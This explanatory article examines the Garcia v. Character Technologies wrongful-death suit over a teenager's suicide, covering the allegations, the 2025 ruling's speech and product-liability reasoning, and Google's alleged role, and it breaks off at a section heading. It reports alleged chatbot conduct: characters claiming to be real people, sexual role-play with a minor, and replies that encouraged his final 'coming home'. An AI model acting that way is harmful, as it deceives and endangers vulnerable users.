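# Garcia v. Character Technologies: the Sewell Setzer III case and its rulings

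## Sewell Setzer's death and his mother's lawsuit

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was a wrongful-death lawsuit over the suicide of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida. He died on 28 February 2024, after about ten months of using Character.AI, an app on which people chat with AI characters. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. It was the first case in a US federal court to accuse an AI company of causing a user's death, according to Jesse Barron's *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (2025), an article in the New York Times Magazine. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims go forward in an order, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court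 tested Garcia's allegations at trial.

### The app in 2023 and 2024

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character Technologies after leaving Google in November 2021. They launched Character.AI on the web in September 2022 and released a phone app later. Character.AI ran on the company's own large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce a plausible next word. Users chatted with the model while it played a celebrity, a teacher, a therapist, or a character from a novel or television series.

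Other users created many of these characters. The original complaint, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024), describes the process. A user entered a name, a one-line tagline and a description of up to 500 characters, and could add an opening greeting and a longer "definition", which usually contained sample dialogue. The user then chose whether to make the character public, available by link, or private. Creators could not see other people's conversations with their characters. The model generated everything a character said except any greeting the creator had written.

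The lawyers argued that even the creator's instructions had little effect on what a character said. They built a character whose description said she would refuse to tell stories, asked her for a story, and got one immediately. Their testing lasted only about two hours, but the point about authorship does not depend on its length. Authorship mattered because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, shields online platforms from liability for what other people post. If the model wrote the chats, Garcia could argue that she was suing the company over its own material rather than its users'.

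The app looked and worked much like an ordinary messaging service. Three dots appeared while a reply was coming, as if someone were typing. Replies contained stammers and fillers such as "Uhm", and according to the complaint, many characters told users who asked that they were real people. Barron noted that a reminder in small type at the bottom of the screen told users that everything the characters said was made up. The company also gave characters voices, first for subscribers in November 2023 and then for everyone by March 2024. Garcia alleged that Sewell used this feature, though she inferred it from emails the company sent him in January 2024.

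The app was free, but subscribers paid $9.99 a month for faster replies and some extra features. Garcia's lawyers said it had about 139,000 subscribers, which would bring in roughly $1.4 million a month against running costs of $30 million. They argued that the company's real return came from its users' data. The app was rated for ages 12 and over until about August 2024, when the rating rose to 17 and over, some five months after Sewell's death.

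### The chronology that Garcia alleged

According to Garcia, Sewell began using Character.AI on 14 April 2023, two weeks after his fourteenth birthday. He talked mostly with characters based on the television series *Game of Thrones*, especially one named Daenerys Targaryen, and many of the exchanges turned into romantic and sexual role-play. He mentioned his age in some chats. By May or June he was spending more time alone in his bedroom, and he quit the school's junior varsity basketball team.

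Sewell had trouble at school in the autumn. The complaint lists six citations for lateness, which Garcia blamed on lost sleep, and one for falling asleep in class. Barron dated the first demerit to 31 August, the day after a very long session on the app, and counted two more in September and seven in October. Late in the year, Sewell started paying for the subscription with a cash card that his parents topped up for the school vending machines.

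Setzer's parents sent him to a therapist, who saw him five times in November and December 2023, diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder, and recommended less time on social media. The therapist did not know that Setzer used Character.AI.

On Friday 23 February 2024 Sewell talked back to a teacher and said that he wanted the school to expel him. His parents took away his phone until the end of the school year. He wrote in his journal that day that he could not stop thinking about "Dany", and Garcia later learned that he had tried to reach the app through her Kindle and her work computer. On Wednesday 28 February he found the phone and exchanged a few last messages with the Daenerys character. He wrote of coming home to her, and the replies urged him to do so. He died that evening. (The order gives the date as 28 February 2025, a misprint.)

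### The parties and the claims

Garcia, a lawyer, recovered some of the chats by resetting her son's password and passed them to two organisations that litigate against technology companies, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project. They filed suit in the Orlando division of the federal court. The court stamped the filing 22 October 2024, but the lawyers dated their signatures 23 October, and *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against Character.AI Over Teen's Suicide* (Miller and Lennett, 2024) also gives the later date. The federal court had jurisdiction because the two sides came from different states, but the claims rested on Florida law.

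Garcia sued for herself and on behalf of Sewell's estate. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, a case page by her lawyers at Tech Justice Law, also lists his father, Sewell Setzer Jr., as a client. The defendants were Character Technologies, Shazeer, De Freitas, Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Garcia agreed to drop Alphabet at a hearing in April 2025. She amended the complaint on 9 November 2024, and Conway ruled on that version. She filed a second amended complaint on 1 July 2025.

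The original complaint had eleven counts, several of which overlap. In plain terms Garcia claimed:

- Strict product liability: the app had a defective design, and those who put it on the market must pay for the harm whether or not they were careless.
- Failure to warn: the defendants knew of dangers to children and did not tell children or their parents.
- Negligence: Character Technologies did not take reasonable care over an app that it could expect teenagers to use.
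- Negligence per se: the company broke a Florida statute that protects minors from sexual conduct online, and breaking such a statute counts as negligence in itself.
- Deceptive and unfair trade practices: the defendants passed characters off as real people, and some of them as licensed therapists.
- Intentional infliction of emotional distress: the defendants' conduct was outrageous enough to go beyond all bounds of decency, and it caused Garcia severe distress.
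- Wrongful death: these wrongs caused Sewell's death, for which the defendants owe compensation.
- Unjust enrichment: the company kept the benefit of Sewell's subscription fees and personal data when fairness required it to give that benefit back.

Garcia also sought damages for the loss of her son's companionship. She asked the court to order the company to warn parents, filter harmful content, limit its use of minors' data and delete models it had trained on improperly obtained data.

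Only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress failed. Conway wrote that Florida courts usually require offensive physical contact for such a claim, and that in any case the conduct was directed at Sewell, not at his mother, who was not present. The parties barely argued some of the claims that survived. On negligence per se, for instance, neither side offered more than bare assertions about whether text messages can amount to simulated sexual activity, and Conway let the claim stand. The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output and that the app is not a product.

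### Why the order proves no facts

All of this came on a motion to dismiss, a request to end a lawsuit before either side gathers evidence. The judge takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true without deciding whether the events happened, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, and asks whether they support a legal claim that is plausible on its face. She does not have to accept legal conclusions presented as facts.

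The order's background section restates Garcia's allegations, as Conway explained at its start, but this is easy to forget because it reads as a straightforward narrative. For example, Conway wrote that "Sewell became addicted to the app" within a couple of months, although no doctor or expert had testified to that. She also acknowledged that discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, might disprove the claim that Google had received Sewell's data.

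### What the public record leaves open

In the complaint, Garcia based her argument for causation on three things: how fast Sewell declined after he started using the app, his therapist's view that some kind of addiction was behind the decline, and the chats themselves, especially the last one. The timing suggests a link, but Sewell may have withdrawn because of the app, turned to it because he was already withdrawing, or both. The therapist's view is weaker support than it seems, because the therapist was thinking of social media and had never heard about Character.AI. Published accounts of the chats differ.

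Barron, who obtained previously unreported chats, found that the replies depended heavily on Sewell's wording. When he wrote openly about suicide, the characters' replies discouraged it. In September 2023, one therapist character suggested that he talk to family or friends or contact a suicide hotline. When he wrote about coming to Daenerys or seeing her soon, the replies encouraged him. A language model continues the text it is given, and without explicit mention of suicide, those messages read like a love story. It is therefore hard to tell from the last exchange alone whether anything in it indicated that "home" meant death.

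This helps the company less than it might seem, because former Google employees told Barron that indirect talk of suicide had been a known and difficult problem with an earlier Google chatbot whose lead engineers were Shazeer and De Freitas. Garcia's lawyers made a similar argument in a March 2025 filing, which Law360 quoted in *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. They argued that the issue was that the defendants had designed a chatbot they knew, or should have known, would do such things.

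The complaint and the ABA Journal report one of the chatbot's replies differently. According to the complaint, when Sewell voiced doubts about a plan to end his life, the Daenerys character answered that this was no reason not to go through with it. In the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, the reply opens with "Don't talk that way", so it reads more like a clumsy attempt to discourage him. It is still a terrible thing for a child to read, but it is much more ambiguous as evidence that the app promoted suicide than the complaint's text suggests.

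The company disputed the sexual material as well. Users could edit a character's replies, and Jerry Ruoti, the company's head of trust and safety, told CBS News in *Florida mother files lawsuit against AI company over teen son's death* that Sewell had rewritten some of them and had written the most graphic ones himself. Garcia had already acknowledged in her complaint that the word "edited" appears under some messages, and said she could not tell whether the originals were more or less harmful. Character Technologies presumably had the originals, but neither side has made them public.

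It is also unclear how far Sewell believed that Daenerys was real, which matters most for the claim of deceptive practices. Garcia alleged that he lacked the maturity to understand that the bot was not real. His journal gives this some support, since he wrote of leaving this reality for the character's fictional world. But in an interview that Fortune reported, Garcia recalled asking him whom he was talking to on his phone. He told her, to her relief, that it was "just an AI bot", not a person. He may have known what the bot was and loved it anyway, or his beliefs may have changed over the months.

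Other things were going on in Setzer's life. Barron mentions that he had high-functioning Asperger's, which the complaint's chronology leaves out, and that he told a therapist character that nobody loved or liked him. His troubles at school had brought him one step from expulsion. Garcia at first thought her son was addicted, the word used throughout the lawsuit. After reading more of the chats and his journal, she came to think that he had been grieving, and that by taking his phone she had unknowingly cut him off from someone he loved. The app may still have been a contributing cause, but these details make any account with a single cause hard to believe.

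Garcia gave her fullest public statement to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 September 2025. She called her son's death the result of prolonged abuse by chatbots and asked Congress to require age checks, safety testing and crisis protocols (*Testimony of Megan Garcia*, 2025). She testified that when Sewell confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him that it was not human and that he needed to talk to a person who could help. That may be true of the Daenerys character, but the therapist character did suggest a hotline.

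She also told the senators that Sewell had written other messages in the minutes before he died. Her lawyers had read them and referred to them in a court filing that month, but she had not been allowed to read them because Character Technologies claimed them as confidential trade secrets.

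## Whether the chatbot's output is protected speech

The First Amendment restrains the government, but American courts also apply it to private citizens' suits against companies, like Garcia's, because a damages award is a court order and the threat of one can silence people much as a statute can. Character Technologies raised a First Amendment defense in January 2025, in the first motion to dismiss in any of the chatbot lawsuits, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

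### The company's argument and Garcia's answer

The motion rested on three premises: the chatbot's output is speech, users have a right to receive it, and courts do not impose liability for harmful speech unless it belongs to an unprotected category such as incitement or obscenity. If all three hold, every claim fails, including the claims that the app is a defective product.

Decades of cases support the third premise. In *Zamora v. Columbia Broadcasting System* (1979), a federal court in Florida refused to hold a broadcaster responsible for a boy who had allegedly become addicted to television violence and copied it. Other courts rejected suits over rap recordings and over a video game that a mother blamed for her son's stabbing. As Calvert (2025) noted in *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?*, the company's motion also cited cases in which speech had allegedly caused a minor's suicide.

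For the second premise, the company relied on listeners' rights, the First Amendment interest of an audience in receiving speech, rather than the speaker's right to utter it. The company argued in its reply brief, quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, that listeners have this right whatever the source of the speech. Calvert thought the approach useful because a court could then avoid deciding whether the chatbot or its makers were speaking. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Goldman thought it also helped the company because it could still deny being a publisher if someone sued it for defamation. But he thought the company had given up some of its best arguments by not asserting its own right to publish.

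Garcia's lawyers disputed that the output was speech. According to Law360, they argued that the First Amendment protects expressions of human will, whereas the model predicts text without understanding it, like a parrot. They said that listeners' rights derive from a human speaker's rights, and that nobody in the case claimed the characters' words as their own. They also argued that even if the output was speech, it was unprotected because it was manipulative and obscene and furthered harmful conduct.

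This answer is in tension with Garcia's own complaint. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2025) quoted passages in which she called the chatbot's replies the defendants' words and said that the defendants control all the characters. In their brief, her lawyers described a system whose makers cannot control its output. The two positions can be reconciled, since a manufacturer may be liable for a failure it never intended. But Garcia needed the company to be connected closely enough to the words to be liable for them, yet not so closely that they counted as its own expression.

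### The users' rights and the missing explanation

In the *Order* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025), Conway first considered whether the company could assert its users' rights. A party to a lawsuit usually cannot assert someone else's rights. The Supreme Court allows it when the party has a close relationship with that person and something hinders the person from protecting their own interests. The Court applies these conditions loosely to sellers.

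Conway's main example was *Craig v. Boren* (1976). Oklahoma barred the sale of weak beer to men under 21 but let women buy it from 18, and the Supreme Court allowed a licensed beer vendor to challenge the law on behalf of the young men. Conway compared Character Technologies to the vendor because Garcia wanted to restrict what the company could supply to its users, and ruled that the company could assert those users' rights.

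She added in a footnote that the chatbot itself is not a person and has no constitutional rights, citing a 1983 decision in which an appeals court rejected a free-speech claim on behalf of Blackie the Talking Cat. Goldman and FIRE both complained that nobody had argued otherwise.

The users' right to receive speech helps the company only if the chatbot's output is speech, and Conway required the defendants to show that it was. She wrote that they had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". They had compared the characters to computer-controlled characters in video games and to people on social media. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects video games in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), when it struck down a California law against selling violent games to minors. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) it recognised that a social media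 site can express itself by choosing which posts to carry.

Conway replied that the defendants had to explain how chatbots resemble protected media, not just assert that they do. Video games are protected because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and the player's interaction with a virtual world, and social media sites because assembling other people's posts into a feed can be expressive. She also cited a ruling that protected video games that tell a story but not those that are merely digital pinball machines.

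FIRE called the comparison with games self-evident, and on the surface the Daenerys chatbot does resemble a game character, since it speaks dialogue and takes part in a plot. But in most games, people write every line of dialogue that a player might reach. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), a commentary published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, relies on a passage in *Brown* that likens games to choose-your-own-adventure books. In those books too, an author has already written every page the reader can choose. A company could still rely on the comparison, but it would have to argue that this difference between games and chatbots does not matter.

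Garcia argued that to count as speech, the chatbot's output had to be expressive and there had to be proof that someone intended to express something. The intent requirement comes from cases about acts such as flag burning, where a court has to decide whether conduct carries a message. The defendants objected that the test applies to conduct, not words. Conway agreed that it came from conduct cases, but reasoned that if conduct must be expressive to count as speech, then speech itself must be expressive.

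That inference is open to doubt. Courts may examine conduct for a message because conduct, unlike language, usually has none. According to one of the opinions Conway quoted, pure speech has never needed a particular message. However, she did not go as far as Garcia asked. She considered whether the output was expressive and looked to Justice Amy Coney Barrett for guidance.

### Barrett's distinction

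Barrett had joined the majority in *Moody* and written a separate opinion about algorithms. She wrote that if a platform's owners decide to exclude posts that support some position, and build an algorithm to find and remove them, the algorithm carries out the owners' expressive choice. She was less sure about an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She also asked whether a human being has chosen to exclude a point of view when owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leave a large language model to determine what is hateful, but she left that question open. Conway thought that Character.AI's output looked more like the AI tool's decisions than like those of an algorithm that follows its owners' choice.

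Some chatbot output carries out a developer's editorial choice. The *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) from two digital-rights groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), gives several examples. Developers program chatbots to decline certain subjects, often with a fixed message. According to the brief, programmers at the social media company X told its chatbot to emphasise claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, and the chatbot then raised them in answer to unrelated questions. Barrett's reasoning would protect output like this because a person chose the message, even though the wording may vary between replies.

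A character on Character.AI is harder to classify. Any greeting that the creator wrote is plainly human speech, and the persona affects the vocabulary and manner of the model's replies. But as far as the allegations show, no person chose the words "please do my sweet king" or considered what they might mean to a boy thinking about suicide. So far this supports Conway's position, because the creator set a general aim and the model generated the words, much as the AI tool Barrett described would determine what is hateful.

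CDT and EFF argued that people can express themselves through a system without controlling each output. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the rules for the early chatbot ELIZA but could not know everything it would say, because its replies often quoted the user. Cable companies have a speech interest in choosing their channels even though they do not control every programme. Developers of modern chatbots also influence the output by choosing the training material and paying people to rate draft answers.

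This is a good reason not to demand that a human approve each sentence, but it is less convincing as an account of this app. The test by Garcia's lawyers showed that a character could ignore its creator's instructions. Other users often wrote the personas, so even a character that followed its persona would not necessarily express anything on the company's behalf. CDT and EFF pointed out that a user who asks for a certain kind of reply is partly expressing himself through it. On that view, some of the role-play was Sewell's own speech.

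Barrett's distinction therefore works better for individual messages than for a whole app. To apply it, a judge would need to know how Character Technologies trained the model, what standing instructions it gave and how closely the model followed them. Those are matters for discovery, and they justify Conway's caution better than the single paragraph in which she applied the concurrence. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose drew a similar line, treating a platform's blocking of speech as protected but not its recommendations. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) strongly criticised that ruling.

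### What Conway decided

Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", and that section's heading adds "at this stage". She cited a ruling from her own district two months earlier, in which the judge declined to dismiss claims at an early stage when there was no binding authority and other courts disagreed.

The judge did not decide whether the output is speech. Character Technologies could have raised the defence again at summary judgment, when a judge may decide a case on the evidence without a trial, and Goldman expected it to do so. Even if the court had then found that the output was speech, it would still have had to address Garcia's fallback arguments. But the company had already lost the main benefit it wanted from the First Amendment, which was an early end to the case.

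Several reports made the ruling sound final. ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot* (2025) reported that the judge had rejected the argument that the First Amendment protects the chatbots. The law firm Akin titled its note *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, which is true only of the footnote about the chatbot not being a person. The note's text correctly explained that Conway had declined to decide at that stage whether the output was protected speech. WUFT (2025), a Florida broadcaster, quoted both of the ruling's qualifiers, "not prepared" and "at this stage".

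Some of the critics made the same mistake. FIRE accurately described the order as a refusal to hold that the output is speech, but then used part of its brief to discuss the consequences of holding that it is not speech.

### The critics and the other side

FIRE first objected that Conway had looked for expression in the wrong place. It argued that developers make expressive decisions when they train and adjust a model, users make more when they write to it, and the output combines the two. FIRE added that courts do not separate speech from the process of making it, because a government could otherwise suppress books without banning them by regulating how they are written. It also objected to the weight Conway gave to Barrett's opinion, since she wrote only for herself and said that the constitutional implications "might" be different.

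FIRE and Goldman both thought Conway should have considered *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard*, which a federal court in Illinois had decided a month earlier. The plaintiffs there claimed that the gaming platform Roblox was addictive. The judge applied the First Amendment because people had developed the algorithms, which produced words and images that their creators intended. The decision is a useful precedent for Character Technologies on addiction but less useful on authorship, because the parties in *Garcia* disputed whether anyone intended the chatbot's particular words.

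Defamation gives FIRE a better argument. Defamation requires a false statement of fact, and people have sued AI companies over false statements by chatbots. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, two days before Conway's order, a Georgia judge applied ordinary defamation law, including the constitutional rules on fault, and ruled for OpenAI against a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as an embezzler. If a chatbot's words are speech when they injure someone's reputation, it would be strange for them not to be speech when they injure a reader. The industry may be inconsistent in the opposite direction, if Goldman is right that companies avoid saying who is speaking so that they can deny being publishers.

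FIRE also said that if AI output had no protection at all, a government could forbid chatbots to criticise officials, or make them leave the Tuskegee Airmen, Black American pilots of the Second World War, out of answers about military history. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, likewise defends protection partly by comparing it with a regime in which the government decides what AI may say. These dangers are real, but they follow from a rule that no AI output is ever speech, and Conway did not adopt that rule.

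AEI objects more specifically to the order, questioning why it should matter whether anyone at Character Technologies made an editorial choice when Conway had just held that the rights at issue belonged to the users. Barrett was writing about whether companies' choices among other people's posts were the companies' own expression.

Dobson Santiago develops this point in *The Listener's First Amendment* (2026). In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to request foreign communist propaganda before the post office would deliver it. The senders included foreign governments, whose First Amendment claims were doubtful, but the recipients could assert their own. A listener can therefore have a right even if the speaker has none, which is a serious problem for Garcia's claim that listeners' rights derive from speakers' rights.

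*Lamont* shows that a speaker need not have rights, but it leaves open whether there must be a speaker at all, because human beings wrote the propaganda in that case. Dobson Santiago would ask instead whether the words that reached the user carried meaning, and Sewell clearly found meaning in them. But Dobson Santiago also warns that companies could use listeners' rights to escape regulation of any product that produces words. The essay would leave claims about a system's functional design outside the First Amendment. Conway made a related distinction between design and content when she let the product claims proceed.

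Published defences of this part of the order are harder to find than attacks on it. In a statement published by the Center for Humane Technology, Garcia's lawyer Meetali Jain praised the ruling for recognising a mother's right to hold companies accountable for a defective product. Her statement gives a reason to welcome the result but does not address the objections from FIRE and AEI.

Megan Iorio, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, said at a panel that the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) held in Washington in September that some, but not all, of what developers do in building chatbots is expressive. She was not directly discussing Conway's reasoning. If she is right, a judge needs to know which choices a lawsuit attacks before deciding whether the First Amendment applies, and Conway did not yet have that information.

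### The attempt to appeal, and later cases

A defendant in federal court normally cannot appeal the denial of a motion to dismiss until the case ends. As FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains, the trial judge can allow an earlier appeal if the case depends on a debatable question of law and answering it might end the case much sooner. Character Technologies asked Conway for permission in June 2025. Google made its own request, with support from two technology trade groups, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025).

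FIRE urged Conway to agree because early rulings on new technology tend to last. Its example was *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the first appellate decision to interpret Section 230, which hundreds of courts later followed. The comparison overstates what was at stake in Orlando, because *Zeran* came from a federal appeals court, whose decisions bind the trial courts below it, while Conway's order binds no other judge.

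Mealey's *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025) reported on 8 July that Conway had refused four requests from outside groups to file briefs on the question, calling such briefs unhelpful. A week later she denied permission to appeal. MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025) reports that she did so because the case would continue even if the defendants won the appeal, and because the appeals court would have to examine Garcia's factual allegations. FIRE had called the issue one of pure, abstract law. Conway evidently thought it depended on the facts, which is consistent with her having put it off in May. The settlement in January 2026 ended any prospect of an appeal in this case.

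The order's influence on later judges is difficult to trace. Dobson Santiago's essay surveying the litigation after the settlement discussed only two rulings about what a chatbot had written, *Garcia* and *Walters*, and found that neither had resolved whether such output is speech. Some later rulings concerned other matters. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to throw out a suit that blames ChatGPT for a murder and suicide. He rejected the argument that the suit should be dismissed because the family had filed a separate one in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

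The speech question came up again in Florida after Vandana Joshi sued OpenAI in May 2026 over the death of her husband, Tiru Chabba, in a shooting at Florida State University. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the accused gunman plan the attack and explained how to use his weapons, according to *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026). By October she was arguing that the First Amendment does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Her case is in a different federal district from Garcia's, but any appeal would also go to the Eleventh Circuit, the court Character Technologies had hoped to reach.

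## Whether the app is a product, and who can be liable for it

Conway put off the speech question and turned to Florida tort law. Garcia's most ambitious claim was strict product liability, which requires a defective product. Character Technologies argued that strict liability did not apply because its app was a service.

### Why courts treat words differently from products

Florida's Supreme Court took its strict liability rule from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. The Restatement's examples of products include a car, a water heater and a chair, but it does not define the term. A later edition defines a product as tangible property that a business distributes for use or consumption. Under that edition, other things, such as electricity, can also count if people distribute and use them in a similar way.

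An app differs from ordinary physical products such as chairs, but it is not clearly excluded from strict liability. When a new kind of case comes up, Florida's Supreme Court considers the purpose of strict liability and what other states have done. It extended the rule to injured bystanders in 1976 and to companies that lease out goods in 1994.

Courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words and images as products. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), a federal appeals court rejected a claim that video games, films and websites had caused a killing. It distinguished an idea from the object that carries it. The maker of a video cassette may be strictly liable if the cassette catches fire, but not if a viewer imitates the film. Otherwise a publisher could be liable for harm a reader caused after reading a book, however careful the publisher had been.

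Courts have disagreed about whether online platforms are products. One California judge found Facebook more like a service, while another compared particular functions of social media sites with tangible goods. Conway relied mainly on a Florida trial court's decision in *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022). The plaintiff had been hit by a driver for the ride-hailing company Lyft and blamed the company's app for distracting the driver. The trial court ruled that the app was a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app, not from ideas expressed in it.

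Conway made the same distinction in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, treating Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app, but not where they arise from ideas or expressions within it.

*Brookes* is an imperfect model for this case because a distracting screen can cause a crash whatever its words mean, whereas the alleged harm to Sewell came through conversations. Conway answered that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". Taken literally, this reasoning would undo the rule about ideas, since a film on cassette cannot influence anyone without the cassette. Her distinction works better if the plaintiff must identify a different design that would have prevented the harm.

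### Applying the line to Garcia's allegations

The missing age checks and reporting tools are matters of design. A judge can see that an app lacks them without reading any chats, and the company could add them without changing anything a character says. The characters' sexual messages and remarks about suicide are content, so Garcia could not win on strict liability just by showing that the last reply Sewell received was terrible.

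Even the design claims would have been hard to prove without discussing content. Sewell was old enough for the app's rating at the time, so an age check that only enforced the rating would have let him in. Garcia would have needed to show that a safer app would have excluded him or given him a more restricted version, and the reason for restricting it would have been what the characters said. A reporting tool might not have helped much either, because Sewell seems unlikely to have reported a character he was in love with.

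The characters' humanlike mannerisms are hard to classify. Conway listed them with the design defects because Garcia alleged that the company had programmed the characters to behave that way. That reasoning fits the three dots that appeared while a reply was coming, which the company could remove without changing the dialogue. But a character's "Uhm" and its insistence that it is a real person are part of the dialogue, as a character's stammer is in a novel, where nobody would call it a design defect.

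Conway's classification still makes some sense, because a habit that a company trains into every character on an app is more like a design choice than any single reply is. But Conway does not develop this idea in the order, and a jury would have needed a clearer test to decide which parts of the characters' behaviour it could consider.

Goldman called the distinction "completely nonsensical". He would never treat intangible things as products, and he argued that an app's design is part of its developer's expression. He also thought nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. This last objection is strong for the mannerisms but weaker for age checks, because the defect there is the missing check, and the content only explains why it matters.

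Goldman added that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks because the First Amendment bars the government from requiring them online. A month later, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on websites with a large share of sexual material. The ruling showed that Goldman's claim was too broad, though it did not concern chatbots.

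### The duty of care and the remaining claims

A negligence claim requires a duty of care, whether or not the app is a product. In Florida, a person ordinarily has no duty to prevent someone else's suicide. There is an exception for those who take custody of the person at risk, such as a hospital that admits a patient it can supervise and restrain. Garcia conceded that the defendants never had physical custody of Sewell. She argued that their control over the app was enough, but Conway noted that she had cited no authority for this.

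Conway found a duty of care on a different basis. Under *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk of harm must reduce the risk or see that others take sufficient precautions. The duty applies only if the defendant is in a position to control the risk. The complaint alleged that the defendants knew of the app's dangers and released it anyway, which was enough at this stage. Garcia would still have had to prove that they failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the death.

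The negligence per se claim survived because neither side presented arguments about it. It relied on a Florida statute that prohibits simulating sexual activity live online for a viewer the sender knows, or should know, is under 16. Goldman questioned whether the defendants had the state of mind the statute requires.

On the failure-to-warn claim, the defendants said Garcia should have alleged that she usually monitored her son's technology or read software warnings. Those habits could matter at trial, because a warning nobody read would not have prevented anything. But Conway knew of no authority requiring a plaintiff to allege a history of heeding warnings. It was enough that Garcia alleged she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known its dangers. Goldman asked whether a warning in the app would have reached her, since her son was the one using it.

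Conway let the deceptive-practices claim proceed on narrower grounds than the complaint might suggest. She noted that Garcia had not specifically alleged that Sewell believed the therapist characters were licensed. But Garcia had alleged that he believed the characters were real, and Conway accepted that their humanlike design could have misled him. Goldman regarded what the characters said about themselves as part of the game rather than as marketing.

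The unjust enrichment claim also survived, because Conway was not ready to decide whether access to the app was adequate compensation for Sewell's data. Goldman pointed out that courts do not normally ask whether the two sides of a bargain are worth the same, and warned that almost every business keeps customer data and uses it to encourage repeat business. The claim was probably the most vulnerable of those that survived, at least where it depended on data rather than subscription fees.

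The claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress failed partly because Garcia had not been present. Conway cited a 1989 case in which parents who learned of their daughter's sexual abuse afterwards could not recover damages. The rule is hard on parents whose children are harmed in secret, but Conway had little discretion to depart from it.

### Google's alleged role

Garcia's case against Google begins with LaMDA, a conversational language model that Shazeer and De Freitas worked on there. According to the complaint, they wanted to release it publicly in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google encouraged them to stay and keep developing the technology, but they allegedly began work on their startup before they left.

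In May 2023 Character Technologies agreed to buy cloud computing from Google, including access to the specialised chips that run AI models. Google received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. On 2 August 2024 the startup announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a non-exclusive licence to its language model. Google rehired both founders and hired several other key employees.

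The deal cannot have contributed to Sewell's death, which came five months earlier. At most, the deal shows how close the companies were. The earlier events matter more to the two theories of liability that Conway considered.

Google argued in its motion that no proprietary Google part had gone into the app and that it was only an investor and service provider. It also denied knowing of any wrongdoing or giving substantial help. After the ruling, Google spokesperson José Castañeda said that Google and Character Technologies were entirely separate and that Google had not created, designed or managed the app or any component of it.

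#### Google as the maker of a part

The maker of a component can be liable for harm caused by the finished product if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. The maker can also be liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

Garcia first had to allege that Google supplied a component. Conway ruled that the app's use of technology similar to LaMDA would not be enough if Google had only made that technology public. She compared this to a case in which generic drug makers copied a brand-name company's label, which did not make that company their supplier. But Garcia also alleged that the model behind Character.AI "was invented and initially built at Google", and that Google had contributed intellectual property to the app.

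On substantial participation, Conway relied on the complaint's allegation that Character.AI would not be a product without the cloud services. She contrasted this with a case in which helping a carmaker design car seats had not been enough. The alleged defect was the model's humanlike quality, which led Sewell to read too much into its words.

This reasoning is weakest where it moves from providing cloud services to participating in the app's design. A company can rent out chips, even specialised ones, without helping to decide how a character talks. The app had also been public for about eight months before the May 2023 agreement, so it evidently could exist as a product without it.

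In an August 2025 sworn declaration, which Garcia later attached to her Senate testimony, Shazeer said that he and his colleagues had built a new model after founding the company. He said the model drew on research he had published while at Google but contained none of Google's trade secrets, private code or private data. He also said that Microsoft and Oracle had supplied the vast majority of the computing power until March 2023.

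If that is right, Google may not have supplied a component in the sense Conway's reasoning requires. But Shazeer, as a defendant, had an interest in the answer, and no court tested his account. Most of Sewell's time on the app also came after Google's cloud agreement, so the earlier use of other suppliers does not show what Google contributed during those months.

Goldman worried that the ruling could make any developer strictly liable when another firm builds on its language model. The legal test is narrower, since the developer must supply a defective model or take a substantial part in integrating it. But if ordinary technical support counts as a substantial part, many developers could be strictly liable.

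#### Google as an accomplice

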